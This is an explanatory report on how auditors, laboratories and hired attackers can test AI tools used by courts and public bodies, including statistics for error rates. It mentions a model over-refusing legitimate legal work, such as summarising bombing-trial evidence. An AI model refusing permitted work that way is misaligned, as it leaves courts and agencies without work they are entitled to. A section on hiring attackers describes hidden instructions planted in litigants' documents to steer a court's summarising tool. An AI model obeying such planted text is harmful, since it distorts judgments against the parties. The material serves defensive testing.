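Suppose a program searches two million payments and flags 4,000, of which 1,000 prove irregular. A tester investigates a random sample of 2,000 payments that the program did not flag and finds two irregular ones. If that rate held for all the unflagged payments, the program would have missed about 2,000 irregularities and found only a third of the total. But two cases are too few for a firm estimate. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the number missed could be between about 240 and 7,200, so the program may have found anywhere from 12 to 80 per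 cent of the irregularities.

A sample ten times as large, with 20 irregular payments, would narrow the range to about 24 to 45 per cent. Few audit offices could afford to investigate 20,000 payments that nobody suspects. Planting false invoices is much cheaper, but it measures only how well the program finds tricks the tester has thought of. A good test would combine both methods. The office could then publish the overall rate and keep the list of missed tricks confidential until it had fixed the program.

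### Nine Dutch algorithms

Auditors have much more experience of examining other people's algorithms than their own. The best-known case is the Netherlands Court of Audit's May 2022 report on nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used. Some of the nine were simple by current standards, but few audit offices had examined working systems in such detail.

The court applied a framework it had published the year before, which covered five subjects:

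- governance and accountability, including who was responsible for the algorithm
- the model and its data
- privacy
- IT controls, such as who could gain access to the system
- ethics, including fair treatment

Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one of the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system they used to predict where and when crimes were likely. Some bodies had outsourced an algorithm without clear agreements about who was responsible for what.

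A pass meant that the public body had the algorithm under adequate control. It did not establish an error rate, and a well-managed program can still produce wrong results. We also can't estimate from these results what share of all Dutch government algorithms would have passed, because the court did not choose the nine at random.

Later audits have been broader but less detailed. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations had listed 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5 per cent appeared in the public register of algorithms. In Canada, Ontario introduced an AI strategy in November 2024, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario later published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). According to AOLE's *Auditor General's Report on Use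 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short notice about the audit, it covered the strategy and how the government approves and monitors its staff's use of AI. Such an audit can show that nobody checks the tools, but finding out whether they work requires a technical test.

### A shared method

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written a joint guide to such tests, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020 and later revised. It covers a system from the decision to build it, through data and model development, to its use and evaluation. For each stage, it lists risks, questions and the documents an auditor should ask for.

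It warns about developers who concentrate on a single measure of performance. A team that tunes a benefit-fraud model to find the most fraud per inspection may not check whether inspections fall mainly on immigrants. The auditor therefore has to compare the developers' measure with what the law requires and calculate the model's errors separately for different groups.

The guide also describes two ways to test a model beyond reading its documents. With the code, the training data and the settings, auditors can retrain the model and check whether they get the same results. If they can't, they can run the finished model on their own data. Only the second method works for most current language models, because no audit office has the data or the computing power to retrain a large commercial model. Auditors can still test the product built on it, for instance by submitting an invented case file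 twice and changing only the claimant's nationality.

An auditor-general may have full access to a ministry's records and still be unable to examine a supplier's software, unless the law or the contract provides for it. The 2023 version of Canada's automated decision-making directive offered a useful precedent. It required departments that licensed proprietary software to ensure that the government kept the right to test it for a specific audit, and to authorise outsiders to do so.

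### Testing for courts and electoral commissions

An auditor-general has several advantages as a tester of AI for other independent bodies. The office takes no instructions from ministers, has strong rights to information and usually publishes its findings. In many countries it already audits the spending of courts and electoral commissions. It normally lacks the power to block a tool, so it can report that a court's drafting assistant is inaccurate and leave the judges to decide what to do. France has proposed going further by making its Court of Audit the AI supervisor for the financial courts.

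The clearest limit on auditors is that they may not review whether a judge decided a case correctly. They may ask whether a court tested its AI assistant before using it and what the assistant cost. Some useful tests could still cast doubt on judgments. If an auditor compared the assistant's summaries with the files of 500 decided asylum appeals and found that 40 summaries left out a medical report, the losing appellants among those 40 would want their cases reopened. The auditor could properly report the omissions, but only a court could decide whether they had affected the results. The auditor should therefore start with invented files, which would reveal the same kind of fault without casting doubt on any particular judgment. The European Court of Auditors works within a comparable limit at the European Central Bank, where it may examine efficiency but not interest-rate decisions.

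Electoral commissions raise a different concern because an auditor-general, though independent of the executive, usually depends for appointment and money on parliament, whose members stand in the elections. A governing majority that has just chosen the auditor could benefit from a lenient report on software that removes names from the voter roll. Appointment rules can reduce this danger. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister can propose a new head of the National Audit Office only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention belongs to the opposition. The head serves a single ten-year term. Where the majority alone appoints the auditor, the parties should at least be able to send their own experts to watch the tests.

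Audit offices face the same shortage of AI specialists as other supervisors. An office with three people who understand machine learning and can read code might examine a handful of systems a year. If it tested every new version of the courts' tools, it would have little time left for the tax authority or the benefits agency, whose algorithms affect many more people. Parliament would have to provide extra money for work on courts and elections, or the office would have to hire a laboratory and supervise it.

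Lastly, an auditor who gives advice may later have to judge it. A court buying its first drafting assistant is likely to ask the audit office which safeguards to demand. If the assistant fails despite those safeguards, the office has to criticise its own recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor faces a similar conflict when it certifies biometric systems and then polices them. Under the Mexico Declaration, audit offices should stay out of the management of the bodies they audit, which guards against such conflicts. An office can follow that rule and still help by publishing the same test criteria for every court and not recommending products. If it has already advised on a particular purchase, a foreign audit office or a university laboratory should do the later audit.

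## How outsiders can test a system without steering decisions

A university laboratory or a foreign audit office with no stake in a court's cases may still influence them if it sees how individual judges work or decides what a good summary contains. But if it has too little access, its approval is worth nothing. How much access it needs depends on the faults it is looking for.

### Levels of access

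Researchers have disagreed for years about how much access to an AI system an auditor needs. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that "black-box" access, in which the auditor can only enter questions and read the answers, was not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can see the model's internal workings can search for inputs that make it fail instead of guessing, and knowing how the developer trained the model helps the auditor decide where to look.

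In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, led the paper, which concerns the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Faults that standard tests bring out |
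| 2. Moderate | Months | A partial view of the system's workings, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results |
| 3. High | Years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | Gradual changes in behaviour and undisclosed training |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception |

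A January 2026 paper described level 1 audits as the best existing practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. At level 1, auditors still take the company's statements largely at face value.

A court that buys a summarising tool cannot make the model's developer open its training records, but the tool also depends on the supplier's settings. If the tool leaves medical reports out of its summaries, a tester who enters invented files will notice the omissions but not learn the cause. The settings may explain the omissions, for instance if the supplier has instructed the model to keep every summary under two pages or to skip scanned documents. Some faults are very hard to find without the settings. In De Robbio's example, a case-law search discards unusual judgments, and the output contains no sign that anything is missing.

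Testers can use usage logs to check, for example, whether judges open the original documents after reading a summary. Only the logs expose judges' reasoning. The settings and the model's internals expose the supplier's trade secrets, so a tester can examine both in depth without learning what any judge thought. A court that refused all inspection on grounds of independence would therefore mostly be protecting those secrets.

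When the tester needs the logs, it can write a program that counts how often judges opened the originals. Court staff would run the program and release only the totals, withholding figures for groups of fewer than, say, 20 judges. Elected judges, like those on Hesse's control commission, could check that the program collects nothing else.

Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one part of it. An auditor would make this mistake by testing the underlying model without the court's settings, or a demonstration version prepared by the supplier. At level 2, auditors compare statistical patterns in the output to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. A court can make this easier by running the model on its own servers, where it stays the same until someone replaces it.

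### Testing a summarising tool from start to finish

Suppose an asylum court decides 20,000 appeals a year and wants to know how often its AI tool makes a serious mistake. It pays a university laboratory from its own budget to find out. The figures in this example are invented.

The court and the laboratory first agree in writing on what counts as a serious error. They might define it as omitting, inventing or misstating a fact that a judge would need to decide a disputed point. Leaving out a doctor's report on scars consistent with torture would qualify, but misspelling a street name normally would not. Judges should write the definition because it depends on the law, and the laboratory should check that different people apply it the same way. Publishing the definition before the test prevents either side from softening it after seeing the results.

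The laboratory then needs realistic files, and the best source is closed cases from before the court introduced the tool. No judge relied on the tool in those cases, so any omission the laboratory finds in its output casts no doubt on the judgment. The laboratory draws 300 case numbers at random from the court's register. The court may withhold a file, for example to protect a witness, but the report must include the number of files withheld.

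A language model's training text may include an old case, just as it may include past inflation figures. The laboratory therefore removes the final judgment from each file and adds 40 invented files that cannot be in any model's training text. The invented files contain deliberate difficulties, such as two relatives with the same name or a late document that contradicts the first interview. The laboratory reports results for these files separately because they are harder than ordinary ones.

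The testers work at the court, on computers that connect only to the tool. The court freezes the tool's version and settings, and the laboratory records both. The laboratory runs each file through the tool once, as a judge would, and then runs 30 of the files ten times each to see how much the summaries vary. All files, summaries and notes stay in the building.

Judges who do not use the tool, perhaps retired ones, grade the summaries separately from outside experts such as asylum lawyers and doctors. A judge is more likely to notice that a missing date decides whether the appeal was in time, while a doctor is more likely to notice that the tool has changed "scars consistent with burns" to "old injuries". Grading separately stops either group from talking the other out of a finding. If the groups disagree, the laboratory publishes both counts.

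The graders need testing too. The laboratory can slip in 20 extra summaries, each with an important fact removed. If the graders notice 16 of these omissions, they are probably missing about one in five of the tool's own errors. The laboratory can also mix in summaries by the court's clerks without telling the graders which are which. Clerks also leave things out, so this comparison helps the court learn whether the tool does worse.

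Finally, the laboratory shows the court a draft. The court has two weeks to correct factual mistakes and remove details that could identify someone, but it cannot change the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for companies. The published report gives the tool's version and settings, the types of file, the definition and the number of errors. It contains no names or case numbers and no recommendation on whether to use the tool, which is for the court to decide.

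### What 300 clean summaries prove

Suppose the graders find no serious error in the 300 closed cases. If the tool's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That is about 4.9 per cent for a true rate of 1 per cent, and lower for higher rates, so the laboratory can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of cases quickly gives nearly the same limit.

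The same method gives an upper limit when the graders do find errors.

| Serious errors in 300 cases | Upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence | Faulty summaries a year at that limit, in 20,000 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 200 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 310 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 420 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 510 |

Even after a clean test, the tool could thus produce almost 200 seriously faulty summaries a year. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent, the laboratory would need about 3,000 clean cases. Before the test, the court should decide what rate it could accept, because that determines how many cases the laboratory has to grade. Insisting on a clean result can also be too strict, because a tool with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would make at least one serious error in 78 per cent of tests of the original size.

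The limit of 1 per cent holds only if the graders notice every error. If they notice four in five, it rises to about 1.2 per cent.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the laboratory had saved money by running only 60 files five times each. It would still have 300 summaries, but a file that causes an error once will probably cause one again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per file and *r* measures how closely runs of the same file agree. With five runs and an *r* of 0.5, the 300 summaries count as about 100 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit no lower than 3 per cent.

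Unrepresentative cases are a worse problem, because no formula corrects for them. Suppose one appeal file in five contains handwritten scans, but the laboratory tests only typed files. If the tool makes a serious error in 10 per cent of the files with scans and none of the typed ones, its overall rate of serious error is 2 per cent, but the laboratory would find no serious errors even if it tested 3,000 typed files. A random sample of 300 files would include about 60 with scans and have only a 0.2 per cent chance of missing the fault.

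A random sample with no errors is weaker evidence about each kind of case than about the whole. If the sample includes 60 files with scans and none has an error, the error rate for such files is probably below about 5 per cent, but the test can't support a much lower limit. If the scans mostly come from applicants of one nationality, the court may want a larger sample of those files.

The result also applies only to the version the laboratory tested. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the 300 summaries are evidence about a product the court no longer uses. The new model may be better on average but worse at reading handwriting. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions on which they depend and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For this to work, the court's contract should require notice of every update and let the court keep the old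 version until the laboratory has tested the new one.

Repeating the test costs less than running it the first time, since the definition and the files already exist. The supplier must not see the files, or it could tune the next version to them. The laboratory should also replace some of them each time. Between tests, court staff could run a few dozen invented files every week. That is too few to measure a low error rate, but it would probably reveal whether the supplier had changed something without telling the court.

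### Hiring attackers

A random sample of old cases shows how often the tool fails by accident, but it reveals little about what happens when a litigant tries to deceive it. Central banks already have a method for commissioning deliberate attacks, TIBER-EU, which the ECB published in 2018 to test financial firms' cyber defences. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) describes controlled attacks on a firm's live critical systems, based on intelligence about real attackers. The ECB revised the method in early 2025 to fit the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that requires selected financial firms to undergo such tests.

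The EU's detailed rules for these tests (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) give roles to five groups. A small control team inside the firm manages the test. An intelligence company works out who might attack the firm and how, and the testers carry out the attack. The "blue team" is the staff who defend the firm. A cyber team at the public authority oversees the process.

The firm's control team hires the attackers, who must meet set standards of skill and experience, and the authority approves the scope. The firm's defenders (the blue team) do not know about the test, because it is meant to show whether they notice an attack. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, which ECB rules have required since their 2025 revision. The authority receives a summary of the findings and the firm's plan for repairs. It then confirms that the test followed the rules,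 but this does not mean that the firm is secure.

Most of this would suit a court. Its president and two or three technical staff could form the control team and choose the attackers, so no ministry would learn the court's weaknesses. The authority's role would be harder to fill. In finance the authority is often the central bank, but for a court the obvious candidate is a national cybersecurity agency, which usually belongs to the executive. A judicial council or an audit office could do the job instead if it had someone who could tell whether the court had made the attackers' task too easy. The ECB cannot credibly oversee a test of itself, but it could ask the Bank of England, which runs a similar scheme called CBEST, to do so.

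Unlike an ordinary hacker, someone attacking a court's AI tool doesn't need to break into anything, because the court accepts documents from every litigant and the tool reads them. A team hired to test the tool therefore needs people who can draft a convincing pleading as well as people who can write code.

Secrecy is also harder to justify in a court than in a bank. Bank staff who unknowingly defend against a mock attack suffer no harm, but a document planted in a real appeal might affect the outcome. The attackers should therefore file their documents in an invented case on the court's real system. Registry staff need not know that the case is invented, but a judge should, because secretly testing a judge's response to a document would be an experiment on judicial decision-making.

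Chance also affects test results, because a language model does not respond identically every time. If a hidden instruction works in only one attempt out of 20, a team that tried it once would probably conclude that the tool was safe. The team would have to try it 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. In an asylum court, a person with a single appeal would gain little from such a weak attack, but the interior ministry, which is party to the most cases, would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success if it used the attack in 50 of them.

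Repairs are also less certain. A bank can close an open connection, but a court cannot stop a model from following instructions in the documents it processes. The court can remove hidden text before the model processes a document, and the supplier may be able to train the model to ignore such instructions. Other courts that use the same product are exposed to the same attack, so the control team should warn them and the supplier at once. It should publish the finding after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, even if the supplier has not repaired the fault. An open invitation like the one in Brazil's public security test would attract ideas that a hired team might miss, but it could not show whether staff notice an attack they do not expect.

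### What a certificate can add

If 40 courts use the same product, a certificate would let them share one test instead of paying for 40. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body separate from the EU, considered certification early. It adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018 and a feasibility study, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, in 2020.

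In the study, Quiniou (2020), a lawyer and academic, examined whether certification should be compulsory and how to certify a system that keeps changing. CEPEJ had also asked whether it could itself certify court AI under its own name.

The Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and cyberjustice at the heart of discussions* announced that an action plan would go to the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body.

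No certification scheme is known to have followed. In 2023 CEPEJ published guidance on putting the charter's principles into practice, which courts can use without a certifier. The route through the Committee of Ministers also raises a question of independence, because the committee represents the member states' governments. A CEPEJ certificate would have been safer than a national ministry's because no single justice ministry could have controlled it. But governments together would have decided whether the scheme existed and how much funding it had.

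A private certifier would have to follow international standards on impartiality. ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, bars them from designing or supplying the products they certify and from advising clients on them. The people who decide on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier must also identify risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners and funding.

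In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published a newer standard, 42006, for certifiers of AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation controls its AI. The standard's final draft bars these certifiers from advising their clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name. The published version keeps a clause on conflicts of interest.

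These rules deal well with a certifier that wants to please a paying client, but less well with one that answers to a government. ISO/IEC 17065 expressly allows government certifiers, so an interior ministry's laboratory could separate its evaluators from its decision-makers, give no advice and still belong to a party to cases before a court. A court that relies on certificates should therefore also require that nobody who regularly appears before it owns, funds or instructs the certifier.

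The court should also check what the certificate covers. A supplier with a certified management system has orderly procedures for handling AI, but its software may still leave medical reports out of summaries. A product certificate is more useful if it specifies the version, the kinds of file and the error rate. With those details, the court would need only a smaller test using its own settings and cases.

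### When governments test the underlying model

Most court tools run on models from a handful of large companies, and governments test some of those models. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Both concentrate on dangers such as models helping people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Neither approves models for courts, but a company may change its model in response to their findings, and the change reaches every product built on that model.

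Such changes can affect legal work even when they are made for unrelated reasons. A model that refuses to discuss explosives might also refuse to summarise the evidence in a bombing trial. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model. A test for a criminal court should therefore include files about weapons, terrorism and sexual violence.

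Government tests can also cover political content. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did. Such findings can help a court choose a model, but a government that can measure one kind of political slant can measure others, and a company that wants government contracts has a reason to adjust its model to the results. Publishing the questions and the scoring method would let outsiders see what the government was rewarding. A court would still have to test the finished product, because a government report on the model does not cover the court's settings or files.

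### When governments exclude a supplier

A government can also influence independent bodies' AI without testing it, by making it harder to buy from a supplier. The US dispute with Anthropic is a recent example. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

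On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the president's order and the designation under the first statute were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

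Neither designation legally prevents a court or the Federal Reserve from using Claude. The first statute concerns the Department of War's national security systems, and Judge Lin found nothing in it that allows the department to exclude a company from other agencies' work. The notice under the second statute, which Anthropic (2026) quoted in its petition to the appeals court, covers the department's own procurements. The president's order was broader, but it was addressed to federal agencies, and the federal courts are a separate branch.

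The courts nevertheless lost a way to buy Claude. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the federal government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches, including the judiciary. The GSA ended that contract after the president's order, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label*. Judge Lin suspended the order's effects in March, but it is unclear whether the offer to the courts resumed. No federal court is known to have used the offer. A court could still buy Claude directly, but would have to negotiate its own price and security terms.

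The Federal Reserve's position is similar. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the chairman of its Board as a defendant. But Judge Lin did not list the Board among the agencies that had cut off Claude or taken steps to do so, and no effect on its work is known. Two other traditionally independent agencies did act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibited the use of Claude the day after the president's order, and within a week the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it from its systems. The order was a social media post, and both agencies acted before any court had considered whether it was lawful.

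Suppliers can spread the effect further. The defence secretary had also announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A legal publisher selling research tools to both the Pentagon and the courts would have had to remove Claude from the courts' product too. Judge Lin found no legal authority for this ban. The Justice Department also told her that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article by the law firm Wiley. By then one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

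The appeals court's reasoning could matter more to independent bodies than the designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any hostile intent. The dissenting judge warned that a company might qualify merely by being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA represents technology companies and has an interest in a narrow reading, but the concern is fair. A court might want a supplier that refuses to let any ministry see judges' prompts. If suppliers could lose government contracts for enforcing such limits, fewer would offer them.

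Governments need some power to exclude suppliers, because a court has few means of discovering that a foreign intelligence service controls a software company, and court files may name protected witnesses. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers limit the role of risky technology suppliers in critical infrastructure. If a government applied such a power to suppliers of courts or electoral commissions, the body affected should receive the evidence, in confidence if necessary, and be able to challenge the decision before a judge. Testing a second product in advance would also be wise, because a court that depends on one supplier may have to choose between an untested replacement and no tool at all.
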